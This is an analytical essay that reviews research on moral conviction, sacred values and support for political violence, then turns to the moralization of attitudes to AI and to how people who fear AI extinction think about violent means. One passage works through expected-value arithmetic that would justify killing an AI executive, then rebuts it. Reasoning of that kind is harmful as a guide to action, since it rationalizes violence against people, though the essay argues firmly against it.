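In 2007, Ginges, Atran and colleagues published experiments with about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinians. Participants read about a hypothetical peace deal in which their side gave up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added a material benefit, and others a symbolic concession in which the enemy gave up something it held sacred. Among people who saw the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased support for violent opposition to the deal, while the symbolic concession reduced it.

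This is the opposite of ordinary bargaining, where a better offer weakens opposition. People with sacred values seem to have taken the benefit as a bribe. But the experiments varied the offer and not the value, so they can't show whether having a sacred value makes someone support violence.

Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021), in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, cite research in which people who called a value non-negotiable were more inclined to endorse extreme acts in its defence, including suicide attacks and the killing of civilians. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* describes brain scans of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona. When they rated their willingness to fight and die for sacred values, brain regions that earlier studies had linked to calculating costs were less active than when they considered other values. They may not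 have been weighing the costs, or they may have found these questions easier because they already knew their answers. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* warns that this study and a similar one recruited people for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to anyone else.

A sacred value is similar to a moral conviction but not the same. Researchers identify sacred values by asking what people would refuse to trade, and moral convictions by asking what people see as right and wrong. Martel and colleagues add that, in theory, a community decides what is sacred, whereas people hold moral convictions independently of authorities and majorities.

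### Conviction compared with identity fusion

Martel and colleagues compared both with identity fusion, in which a person defines herself by a cause or group, so that defending it feels like defending herself. In six studies with 1,272 people in total, participants reported how non-negotiable their position on gun control or abortion was, how much it reflected their core moral beliefs, and how much they agreed with statements such as "I am one with my position on gun control". They then rated their willingness to fight or die for the position.

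Moral conviction, considered by itself, predicted this willingness in all six studies. The table shows which of the three measures still predicted it to a statistically significant degree when a single model accounted for all three.

| Study | Participants | Sacred value | Moral conviction | Identity fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gun control | 291 Americans | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. Gun control | 108 Americans | No | No | Yes |
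| 3. Gun control | 113 Americans | No | No | Borderline (p = 0.054) |
| 4. Abortion | 275 Americans | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Abortion | 288 pro-choice Americans | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Abortion | 197 Spaniards | No | No | Yes |

Fusion was clearly the best predictor, but moral conviction may still matter. People may come to define themselves by a cause partly because they think it is morally right, and if so, comparing people with equal fusion hides some of conviction's influence. The three measures also overlapped substantially (conviction and sacred values correlated at 0.53 to 0.72), which makes their effects hard to separate in samples of 108 or 113.

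In the Spanish study, Martel and colleagues also threatened some participants' view of themselves by telling them that a group of psychologists had evaluated them and concluded that they were wrong about themselves on four of five traits, such as shyness and stubbornness. Among these people, each extra point of moral conviction went with 0.68 points more willingness to fight or die for their position on abortion, compared with 0.06 among people who received no feedback. This is some support for Skitka's value protection model, in which people defend their moral convictions to protect their sense of who they are. However, each group had only about 65 people, and none of the five US studies tested the same threat.

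Willingness to fight or die for a cause also differs somewhat from support for illegitimate means. A hunger striker could agree with one of the statements, "I would sacrifice my life if it advanced my position on gun control", and still refuse to hurt anyone.

### Moral language and violent protest

In 2014, Michal Reifen Tagar and colleagues, including Skitka, published a study of Jewish Israelis' policy preferences in the conflict with the Palestinians. Right-wing Israelis tend to prefer tougher policies than left-wing Israelis, and the study found that this link was stronger among people with moral conviction about the issue. This would mean that conviction moves people further toward the policies their side already prefers, rather than making people in general more violent. The study also asked about what a government should do, and military action by a state is not necessarily an illegitimate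 means in the sense used here.

Marlon Mooijman and colleagues (2018) analysed 18 million tweets from the time of the 2015 Baltimore protests, which followed the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man whom the police had arrested. People used more moral language on days with violent protests, and the number of moral tweets in an hour predicted how many arrests the police made later.

This evidence is suggestive, but the number of arrests depends on the police as well as the protesters. The people tweeting may not have been the people protesting, and an event such as a funeral could lead to both moral tweets and clashes without one causing the other.

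Mooijman and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. People were more likely to accept violence at a protest when they saw the issue as moral, but this depended on how far they believed others shared their view. This is a little surprising, since other studies have found that moral conviction helps people resist group pressure. The two results are compatible if people can hold a moral view without others' agreement but want that agreement before they endorse violence.

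In 2020, Clifford Workman, Keith Yoder and Jean Decety published a brain-imaging study of the same question. A few dozen participants reported their moral convictions on several political issues. Then, in a scanner, they judged how appropriate violent protests were, some for causes they supported and some for causes they opposed. The stronger the moral conviction, the more the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, responded to violence for the participants' own side. Workman and colleagues concluded that conviction raises the subjective value of such violence and can override the natural aversion to harming people.

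The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The ventral striatum responds to many things, and a participant might have found it rewarding to see her cause on the screen, whatever she thought of the violence. The study also compared violence for one side with violence for the other, so a participant could have responded more to her own side's violence while disapproving of both.

### Convictions about ends and convictions about means

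All of these studies measured convictions about an end, such as legal abortion. People can also have moral convictions about means, for example that it is wrong to hurt anyone for a political cause. Suppose two people are equally convinced that abortion is murder. One also believes that all killing is wrong, and condemns a man who shoots an abortion doctor. The other has no firm view about violence and thinks the shooting was regrettable but justified. Both would get the same score on the usual questions about moral conviction on abortion.

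Moral conviction should therefore encourage or restrain violence depending on what the conviction is about. This may be one reason the average relationship between conviction and violent action was so weak in the studies by Pauls and colleagues. Many people who cared deeply about religious discrimination or the climate presumably cared about nonviolence too.

Zaal's experiment at Leiden is one of the few to have measured people's moral attitudes toward both an end and the means to it. It suggests that conviction about an end can make people less restrained by their objections to the means, at least if they see the end as a duty. But the sample was small, and the experiment concerned sabotage more than violence against people.

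*How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence* (Nussio, 2023) provides evidence on restraint from a much larger sample and concerns a more serious act. Nussio surveyed 2,183 residents of Mexico City, where crowds sometimes beat suspected thieves, a practice known locally as lynching. Participants heard about a man who robs a woman at knifepoint. A passer-by subdues him, then a large crowd gathers and insults and punishes him. About 71% agreed with what the crowd did.

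Half of the participants, chosen at random, answered 38 questions about their moral beliefs first, and the others answered them afterwards. Answering the moral questions first lowered people's average willingness to join such a crowd from 2.42 to 2.15 on a four-point scale. It also raised the share who expressed a compassionate emotion, such as pity, when asked what they felt about the thief, from 13.7% to 20.6%.

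People who have just answered questions about morality might only want to appear more moral to the interviewer. Nussio checked for this by asking respondents whether they had ever taken part in a lynching, and the moral questions did not affect how many said yes. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because people can adjust a stated opinion more easily than they can deny something they have done.

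It is also unclear which of the 38 questions had the effect. They covered loyalty, authority and purity, but also whether it is ever right to kill somebody and whether torture is acceptable, so the experiment may have reminded people specifically of their convictions about means. Questions only about the evil of crime or the duty to protect one's neighbours might have made people more willing to join the crowd.

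Some of Nussio's other results point in that direction. He measured how much weight people gave to loyalty, authority and purity compared with avoiding harm and being fair, and called the difference group-oriented moral beliefs. This measure ranged from −2.9 to 1.9, and willingness to take part in a lynching was 0.27 points higher for each additional point. Nussio compared people within the same neighbourhood and adjusted for religion, trust in government and past involvement in fights, but he could not assign these beliefs at random, so group-oriented people may differ in other ways too. People with more group-oriented beliefs were also somewhat more willing to call the police on the crowd, which fits respect for authority but not general support for mob justice.

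Nussio's survey shows that moral beliefs can be related to violence in either direction. It does not show that the strength of a person's conviction matters, because Nussio did not measure moral conviction, and moral foundations such as loyalty are a poor guide to it.

### Obsessive and harmonious passion

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the way people pursue a cause also matters. They use a theory that distinguishes two kinds of passion. A person with obsessive passion feels compelled to pursue her cause, ties her self-worth to it and neglects the rest of her life. A person with harmonious passion may care just as much but can put the cause aside to spend an evening with friends.

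For *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries. Depending on the country, participants were supporters of the governing party, Muslims or Hindus; in the United States, they were Democrats and Republicans. They rated their willingness to use violence for their group, for instance by attacking people who ridiculed it. The researchers tested the strongest predictors from an earlier meta-analysis together to find which still mattered after accounting for the others.

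The three consistent predictors were obsessive passion, perceived discrimination against one's group, and "moral neutralization", meaning a readiness to justify violence. Harmonious passion was not a consistent predictor. Once the researchers accounted for the three main factors, the kind of cause people supported added little to the prediction.

The result for moral neutralization is less informative than it looks, because people who think violence is justified will be more willing to use it. One item on the scale was "It is alright to fight to protect your friends." Someone could agree because she has suspended her moral standards, as the theory of moral disengagement describes, or because defending friends is one of those standards. Her score would be the same in both cases. Either way, the scale measures a belief about means, and it predicted violent intentions better than commitment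 to the cause did.

*The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism* (Bélanger, Snook and colleagues, 2026) studied American political and religious groups in more detail. The table gives the correlation of each kind of passion with support for political violence in the five samples where both were measured.

| Sample | People | Average support for violence (1 to 7) | Correlation with obsessive passion | Correlation with harmonious passion |
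|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 202 | 1.29 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Republicans | 232 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Muslims | 277 | 1.98 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Republicans, second sample | 294 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Environmentalists | 236 | 2.54 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Obsessive passion is more strongly correlated with support for violence than harmonious passion is in all five samples. But harmonious passion is also positively correlated with it, significantly so in three of the five. Much of that correlation is probably due to the two kinds of passion tending to occur together. Still, these correlations are no evidence for the paper's suggestion that harmonious passion protects against support for violence.

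The researchers also tried to induce obsessive passion. They asked 315 environmentalists to write about a time when they either had difficulty controlling their urge to get involved in the cause or felt that it was in harmony with the rest of their lives. Support for violence averaged 1.56 in the first group and 1.40 in the second, and its correlation with the writing task was only 0.08, which was not significant. The researchers nonetheless wrote in the abstract that the obsessive mindset increased endorsement of violence. People who wrote about obsession did identify slightly more with pictures of villains, and those who identified with villains supported violence more. A mediation analysis can find a significant indirect path like this even when there is no clear overall effect.

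In another experiment, 179 supporters of Black Lives Matter wrote a story in which they were either truly evil or having lunch. Afterwards, those who wrote the evil story supported violence somewhat more than the others did (an average of 2.19 compared with 1.77), though both averages were well below the middle of the scale.

Neither paper measured moral conviction, but the distinction between the two kinds of passion could help explain why so few people with moral convictions support violence. Strong moral convictions are common, while obsessive passion seems fairly rare, with Democrats and Republicans averaging about 2 on a seven-point scale. If violence appeals mainly to people who have both, most people with strong convictions will reject it.

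### What survey approval is worth

Nearly all of this research relies on surveys that ask people whether they approve of violence or would use it. Sean Westwood and colleagues (2022) noted that published estimates of American support for political violence ranged from 8% to 40%, with a median of 18.5%. In four experiments with 4,904 people, they traced much of this support to vague questions and inattentive respondents. When they asked more specific questions and accounted for inattention, their median estimate was 2.9%.

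Ryan Kennedy (2025), in *Support for Violence in the U.S*, examined the problem of vague questions. He asked 502 Americans whether political violence by citizens is ever justified, a question from a widely reported YouGov poll. Of these, 73 (14.5%) said it sometimes is, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had in mind.

Many were thinking of the American Revolution, the French resistance to the Nazis or a future dictatorship. Only 15 people, 3% of the whole sample, were thinking of the present-day United States. Of the 73, 63 said violence should be a last resort, and only 3 saw it as something to use before other options had run out.

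Kennedy calls these results preliminary, partly because another AI model classified the interviews, although he also read them himself. People may also have toned down their views when asked to explain them. According to *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), a summary of his research by IDEA, an institute at Ohio State University, the AI interviews seem to have influenced people's opinions as well as clarified them. But Kennedy's main point, that someone can approve of the French resistance without endorsing the shooting of a senator, does not depend on the exact figures.

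Inattentive answers can be just as misleading, because so few people really approve of violence. Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes/no question about whether they approve of violence, 2% truly approve, and 5% answer at random. Of the 9,500 who pay attention, 190 say yes. Of the 500 who answer at random, about 250 say yes. The result is 440 apparent supporters, or 4.4%, which is more than twice the true figure, and most of them answered at random.

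Some careless respondents distort the results more than random answers would. Kennedy cites Pew research that found 4% to 7% of respondents in most online panels are "bogus" and tend to agree with whatever they are asked. If all 500 careless people in the example said yes, the survey would show 690 supporters, or 6.9%.

In a May 2026 poll, Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), 504 Americans rated how acceptable it would be to physically assault someone in support of a political cause they agreed with. About 86% called it unacceptable and 6.9% called it acceptable. Another 496 people answered the same question about a cause they disagreed with, and 6.3% called the assault acceptable.

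Many of the people in the second figure probably misread the question or didn't care what they answered, since it is hard to see why anyone would approve of an assault for a cause they oppose. If so, the same is probably true of many of the 6.9%. Sharing the cause made almost no difference to approval, which is evidence against the idea that people readily excuse violence for their own side. However, the poll was too small to rule out a difference of three or four percentage points, and respondents were not asked whether they saw the cause as a moral issue. A few people with strong convictions could excuse such an assault without visibly changing the average.

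Careless answers can also make unrelated things look related. Suppose that the 9,500 attentive people in the example divide equally into those with strong and weak moral convictions, and that 2% of each group approve of violence, so conviction makes no difference. Now add 500 people who agree with everything, and so report both a strong conviction and approval of violence. Among people with apparently strong convictions, 595 of 5,250 now approve (11.3%), compared with 95 of 4,750 (2%) among the rest. A researcher would conclude that conviction makes people more than five times as likely to approve of violence. Westwood and colleagues found that inattention had made the relationships between support for violence and other characteristics look about four times as strong as they were.

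This could affect the studies of obsessive passion. Most people score low on obsessive passion, identification with villains and support for violence, so someone who answers at random will score near the middle on all three and look like an obsessive who identifies with villains and favours violence. The sample of environmentalists in the last row of the table is the most suspect. Their average support for violence was a full point higher than that of the environmentalists in the writing experiment, and those who supported violence also tended to say that heroes harm innocent people. Bélanger and colleagues interpret this as "moral inversion", in which people come to see villains as justified and heroes as harmful, but careless answers would produce much the same pattern. They recruited through a service that screens out low-quality respondents, which reduces the problem but may not remove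 it.

Careless answers are unlikely to explain all of these findings. As part of the 40-country project, Bélanger and colleagues also surveyed 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons, who completed the questionnaire in prison rather than through an online panel. Obsessive passion and readiness to justify violence were again associated with violent intentions, but the result for perceived discrimination was weaker.

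### From approval to action

Even people who sincerely approve of violence may not act on it. Lynching is common enough in Mexico City that Nussio could survey people about their own conduct. In the survey, 45.2% of participants said they would take part in punishing a thief, but only 9.6% said they had ever done so. The correlation between willingness and past participation was 0.25, so they shared only about 6% of their variation.

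Some of that gap reflects a lack of opportunity, since only about 23% had ever seen a lynching. But joining a lynching is unusually easy, because a crowd is already there, most people approve, and the police rarely arrest participants. People who say they would use violence should be much less likely to do so when it requires planning and risks a long prison sentence. If 2% of American adults truly approve of political violence, that is more than five million people, and only a tiny fraction of them ever attack anyone.

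Most research on people who have fought is about something other than moral conviction. Martel and colleagues cite a study of militiamen in Libya's 2011 civil war, which found that fusion with their battalion was related to whether they volunteered for the front line or provided logistical support. The prisoners in Spain had been convicted of jihadist offences, but the researchers measured their current intentions and had no comparison group of equally devout Muslims who had never broken the law. Da Costa and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that linked threats to people's symbols or morals with political violence, but it counted attitudes and intentions as well as violence that people reported.

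None of these studies measured people's moral convictions and then recorded who later became violent. Such a study would have to be enormous. If one person in 10,000 committed political violence each year, a survey of 10,000 people would include, on average, one such person a year, and researchers could learn almost nothing from comparing that person with everyone else. They can find many more violent people in prisons, but the offence, the trial and the time in prison may have changed what those people believe.

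## 2018–2026: Attitudes to AI become moral convictions

People have had decades to form their views on abortion and the death penalty, but many have only recently had to decide what they think of a chatbot or a hiring algorithm. Researchers can therefore study attitudes to artificial intelligence while they are still becoming moral convictions, and can try to bring about that change.

### Messages that moralize

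Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, tested the effect of moral arguments in three experiments with Americans. In the first, people read a neutral description of a crime-surveillance technology, then rated how much they supported it and how strongly they held their view as a moral conviction. A week later they read the description again, and everyone except a control group also read an argument against the technology. Some read a moral argument, about either harm and misuse or the loss of freedom, and others read a practical argument that the technology was expensive and inefficient. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

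The second experiment used a hiring algorithm, with a moral argument about harm and bias. The third did the same but measured attitudes only once, after the message. The table gives each message's effect compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Message | Effect on support | Effect on moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime surveillance (2,151 people) | Harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
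| | Loss of freedom | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Cost | −0.43 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Hiring algorithm (1,590 people) | Harm and bias | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Cost | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Hiring algorithm (1,015 people) | Harm and bias | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| | Cost | −0.67 | −0.20 |

The practical message turned people against the technology about as effectively as the moral ones, but the two had opposite effects on conviction.

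These experiments are valuable because they changed conviction by random assignment, while most earlier studies only measured the convictions people already had. They also add to the evidence that moral conviction differs from attitude strength, since the message about cost in the third experiment made people's attitudes more certain and more extreme but reduced their moral conviction.

The third experiment also tested willingness to compromise. Participants read about two candidates for mayor who shared their view of the algorithm, one of whom would vote against any proposal that conflicted with that view. People who had read the moral message supported this candidate 0.22 standard deviations more than the control group did. Participants also played a game for money, choosing one of six policies that ranged from full use of the algorithm to none. Each person's opponent held the opposite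 view, and the two had a deal only if they chose the same policy. People who had read the moral message chose policies that gave the opponent a smaller share than the control group did, by 0.16 standard deviations.

That is a small difference. If one person from each group were picked at random, the one who had read the moral message would be less willing to compromise about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had also predicted that the practical message would make people more willing to compromise than the control group, but it had no significant effect. Practical arguments seem to make an attitude less moral without making people noticeably more willing to compromise.

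Conviction itself may not be what made people less flexible, because the moral message also strengthened their attitudes in every other way the researchers measured, and made them angrier and more disgusted. People also answered right after reading the message, so the effect could have faded within a day. And refusing to compromise is usually legitimate, as when someone votes for a stubborn mayor.

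### Opposition to AI in headlines and surveys

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, begins with 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, drawn from a large collection of American English. Headlines about AI used moral language about as much as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies that many people oppose on moral grounds. Another version of the preprint adds that moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

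Headlines are an indirect measure of public opinion. A headline about students who cheat with a chatbot contains a moral word, but that word describes what the students did, and the journalist and the reader may not object to chatbots.

The researchers therefore also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues call this "few participants", which is a fair description of 6% but hardly of 44%. Still, opponents were a minority for every use, and an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* says that most participants did not oppose using AI.

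The researchers then tested whether the opponents' reasons were moral. Their main test was for consequence insensitivity, meaning that people would still oppose a use of AI however much good and however little harm it did. They also tested for quantity insensitivity, the view that a little of something is as wrong as a lot, and universalism, the view that it is wrong everywhere, even where people accept it. Most opponents gave the moral answer on each. In the earliest version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, however, this was true only for AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI. Most opponents of the fourth use, chatbots, apparently did take risks and benefits into account.

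The size of the moralized group differs between uses of AI. If just over half of opponents are insensitive to consequences, the moralized group makes up about 3% of the public for the least opposed use and about 22% for the most opposed.

### Grading without AI

To test whether people who call AI wrong in a survey also avoid using it, the researchers invited participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, for a grading task in which using AI could benefit them. Those who had moralized AI more in the survey used it less, with use 42% lower for each additional standard deviation of moralization.

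The figure is relative. If people with average scores used AI for 10 of 20 pieces of grading, those one standard deviation higher would use it for about 6, and those two standard deviations higher for about 3.

This is better evidence than most of the research on conviction and conduct, because it records what people did and because the task came too late to influence their survey answers. But people who moralize AI may also have less practice with it or doubt its accuracy, and either could make them avoid it. For example, a participant who thinks AI is bad at grading might not believe that using it would benefit her, however the experiment was set up.

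The behaviour is also a form of abstention that breaks no rule, like a vegetarian's refusal of meat. It shows that people will make a sacrifice for their view of AI, which is different from imposing one on somebody else.

### One attitude or many

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues used structural equation modelling, a method for testing which hidden factors could produce a pattern of answers. They found that a single factor best explained how people moralized the various uses of AI. Someone who thought AI art was wrong also tended to think legal AI was wrong, although the two have little in common. They concluded that people have a generalized moral sentiment about AI and do not weigh the risks and benefits of each use separately.

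*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. The study covered 100 ways to use or treat AI, from having a romance with a robot to letting AI decide criminal sentences. Each of 589 Americans saw 12 of them, ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability) and rated how acceptable each was. The five qualities predicted each use's average rating very accurately. About 37% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses, so people agreed to a fair extent on which were less acceptable.

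The two results are compatible because Eriksson and colleagues mainly studied differences between uses of AI, while the single factor describes differences between people. Suppose three people rate the acceptability of AI art at 2, 5 and 7, and each rates AI sentencing one point lower because it seems riskier. Risk then fully explains why sentencing scores below art. It does not explain why the first person rates both uses so much lower than the third does, but a general attitude to AI could.

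Even so, a single factor need not be a moral sentiment that precedes reasoning. A person could oppose AI art, legal AI and AI companions because she has concluded that the companies behind them can't be trusted, and her answers would be just as closely correlated. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites research by Schepman and Rodway that links negative attitudes to AI with distrust of corporations. Schepman and Rodway also found that people can have positive and negative attitudes to AI at once, so general opinion of AI has more than one dimension, even if moral opposition has only one.

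### "My view would not change"

The early versions of the preprint go further and treat consequence insensitivity as a sign that opposition comes from intuition, with reasons added afterwards. This interpretation has some support, because opponents who moralized AI typically defended their view in practical terms. If someone says she opposes legal AI because it makes mistakes, but also says she would oppose it even if it did more good than harm, mistakes cannot be her whole reason.

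But they may be part of it. People often have several objections and mention the one they expect others to accept. For example, a pacifist at a budget meeting might argue that a new fighter jet is too expensive, even if he has spent years thinking about pacifism.

A carefully reasoned principle produces the same answer as a gut reaction, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Many people would say that torture is wrong whatever it achieves, and philosophers have defended that view at length. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) sorted people's written reasons for accepting or rejecting uses of AI into cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which gives an action or a being value in itself. Under this classification, a person who disregards benefits can still be reasoning.

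An illustrator might object to image generators because companies trained them on artists' work without permission. She might tell a researcher that even huge benefits would not change her mind, because benefits to other people do not make up for taking her work. Yet she might drop her objection at once if a company paid the artists. In that case, she would still be quite sensitive to evidence about how companies use artists' work, even though the generators' benefits do not sway her.

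Some people may also refuse to accept the premise. A respondent who is sure that AI companions make people lonelier has to imagine ones that don't, and may answer about the real ones instead. People can also be wrong about what would change their minds.

Researchers could better distinguish intuition from principle by asking each person about a case without the wrong they name. If the illustrator still opposed a generator trained only on work whose artists had been paid, and kept finding new objections, intuition would be the better explanation. Researchers could also test whether she applies her principle outside AI, for example to a human artist who copies others.

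In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that it could be reasonable to oppose AI regardless of its consequences, and asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and moralization. A survey can't answer that question, but it is a better one than whether such opponents are thinking at all.

### Machines that decide to kill

Opposition to autonomous weapons is perhaps the clearest case of a moral principle about AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. They measured principled opposition with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Participants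 also rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to finding and destroying enemy units with no human involved.

The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country. Principled opposition was related to people's views of that system, but only weakly to their views of military AI in general. Those general views depended more on whether people thought AI was beneficial to society and whether they favoured military force.

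People who hold this principle seem to apply it to the case it covers and not to everything involving AI. This is what one would expect of a principle, and it differs from the general sentiment that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues describe. But the result is less impressive because the three statements are about almost the same thing as the sixth use, so they were nearly certain to be closely linked.

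The statements also don't prove that people disregard consequences. Someone could call autonomous weapons morally unacceptable because she expects them to kill civilians by mistake, and change her mind if the weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Jungherr and colleagues designed the scale to capture principle, but it includes no item about such a case.

This is also a conviction about means, so a stronger one should make people more restrained, even in a war they support.

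### Opposition to AI and fear of extinction

These studies measured opposition to particular uses of AI, and the outcomes they recorded were use of AI, willingness to compromise and support for weapons. None measured whether people believe that AI could kill everyone, or whether they would accept lies, sabotage or violence to prevent it. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured both moral conviction about extinction risk and acceptance of illegitimate means in the same people.

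The studies that mention risk don't separately measure concern that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In the study of 100 uses, participants could tick "It is risky" for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Jungherr and colleagues did ask whether unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence, but they combined this question with three others about AI's risks, which covered unemployment, loss of control over people's lives and the manipulation of voters.

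Jungherr and colleagues unexpectedly found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses. They suggest that some people think a dangerous technology is one their country must have. Careless respondents who agreed with everything could also have produced this result. Either way, one can't assume that people who think AI is dangerous will oppose every use of it.

Testing for consequence insensitivity is especially likely to miss moral conviction in people who fear extinction. Suppose a woman thinks advanced AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and wants governments to stop companies from building it until they can show that it is safe. If a researcher asks whether she would still oppose AI that proved safe and beneficial, she will say no, because the danger is her reason. The test would classify her opposition as pragmatic. Yet she might well give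 the highest answer on the usual questions about moral conviction, since she thinks risking everyone's life is plainly wrong.

The illustrator would get the opposite result on the first test, and may think that talk of extinction is science fiction. The share of Americans who would oppose AI art whatever its benefits is therefore very weak evidence of how many people see extinction risk as a moral matter, and even weaker evidence of what those people would do. The woman's conviction, unlike that of someone who thinks AI art is wrong in itself, depends on a factual belief, so good evidence of safety could in principle end it. But while she believes in the danger, she also believes that far more is at stake than in any dispute over art or hiring.

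## 2023–2026: What people who fear extinction from AI say and do about means

People who fear extinction from AI seldom argue that the danger justifies doing almost anything to stop it. Their critics make this argument more often, and some of them say that anyone who truly believed in the danger would already be bombing AI companies.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, and that killing one executive would reduce the chance to 9.9%. By his figures, the killing would save 8 million lives on average. By this reasoning, the harm of killing one person is very small compared with 8 million deaths, and the harm of a lie or a broken window is even smaller.

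A person could work through this calculation without any feeling about right and wrong and still end up tolerating nearly any means, as people with moral convictions are claimed to do. Most people who fear extinction accept that the stakes are this high and still reject violence.

### Would violence work?

The man's calculation assumes that the killing would make AI safer. Suppose instead that it has a one in three chance of lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and a two in three chance of raising it by the same amount. The killing would then cause about 2.7 million deaths on average. High stakes increase the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of a success, so they don't help anyone decide whether to attack.

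Campaigners against AI risk give several reasons to expect an attack to backfire. The company would appoint a new executive, and its competitors would carry on. Opponents could use the attack to discredit everyone who warns about AI, and governments could use it to justify cracking down on dissent. Governments might also treat AI as a national security issue, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder.

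These campaigners often cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. However, those campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or win independence, not to regulate an industry. Movements that face a brutal government also turn to violence more often, and they would probably have failed more often even without it.

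Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the 1960s is closer to ordinary politics. He found that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans, while nonviolent ones helped the Democrats. But Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found in experiments that radical tactics by one part of a movement can increase support for its moderates. An attack would probably do the cause more harm than good, but the evidence is indirect because none of this research concerns the killing of an executive.

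This objection also has a weakness as a restraint. It depends on a forecast, so it gives a person no reason to hold back if he becomes convinced that his own attack would be the exception.

### Can people trust their own judgment?

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than twenty years. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he argued that evolution has made people prone to seize power while sincerely believing that they do it for everyone's good. He therefore thought that people who conclude they must do something terrible to help the world should distrust that conclusion, and should follow a rule of refusing even when the act seems right.

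Suppose 1,000 people are equally certain that a killing would save the world, and only one of them is correct. If they all follow Yudkowsky's rule, they avoid 999 pointless killings but also forgo the one that would have worked.

Someone who still trusts the arithmetic could answer that a one in a thousand chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 8 million lives on average, far more than the 999 people who would die for nothing. The arithmetic therefore supports the rule only if mistaken attacks also do damage on a huge scale, for instance by wrecking an international agreement. Otherwise, people have to keep the rule without redoing the sum each time. Yudkowsky recommended this in another essay from 2008, *Ethical Injunctions*, arguing that people should keep to some prohibitions even when they seem to have a good reason to break them.

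A person who accepts such a prohibition has a conviction about means as well as ends. She can still believe that AI is dangerous, but she must doubt herself when the danger seems to call for an atrocity. Some campaigners instead defend their movement by saying that the danger is a fact, not an ideology. That is a much weaker safeguard, because people in violent movements also think their core beliefs are facts. Those who bombed abortion clinics, for example, said they were preventing the murder of unborn children.

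### Should only states use force?

In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. A week later he argued in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of chips used to train AI and track every such chip sold.

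He also wrote that if a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said they should also accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

Many readers took this as a call for violence, and in a sense it was. But Yudkowsky was proposing a law that states would announce in advance and enforce against anyone who broke it, and he has rejected attacks by individuals. Most people already make this distinction when they accept that police may use force to arrest a burglar but would object to a neighbour breaking down the burglar's door.

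The comparison works best for countries that have signed the agreement. The United Nations Charter allows states to use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. An airstrike on a country that had not agreed to the moratorium would break the accepted rules unless one of those conditions applied. Reserving force for states therefore rules out lone attackers, but it does not make every use of force by a state legitimate.

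Governments can also misjudge when the end justifies the means. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. A treaty would at least require many people to agree in public before anyone used force, which would help protect against one person acting on their own certainty.

Yudkowsky's article shows that a person can be flexible about some constraints and strict about others. He was willing to risk nuclear war, which most people would consider unthinkable, but not to endorse a bombing by a private citizen. If a survey's only question were whether force is ever justified to stop dangerous AI, he and such a bomber would both answer yes.

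### What activist groups allow

PauseAI, which campaigns for governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, rejects all illegal action. The group describes its methods as strictly nonviolent and gives petitions and public education as examples, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026).

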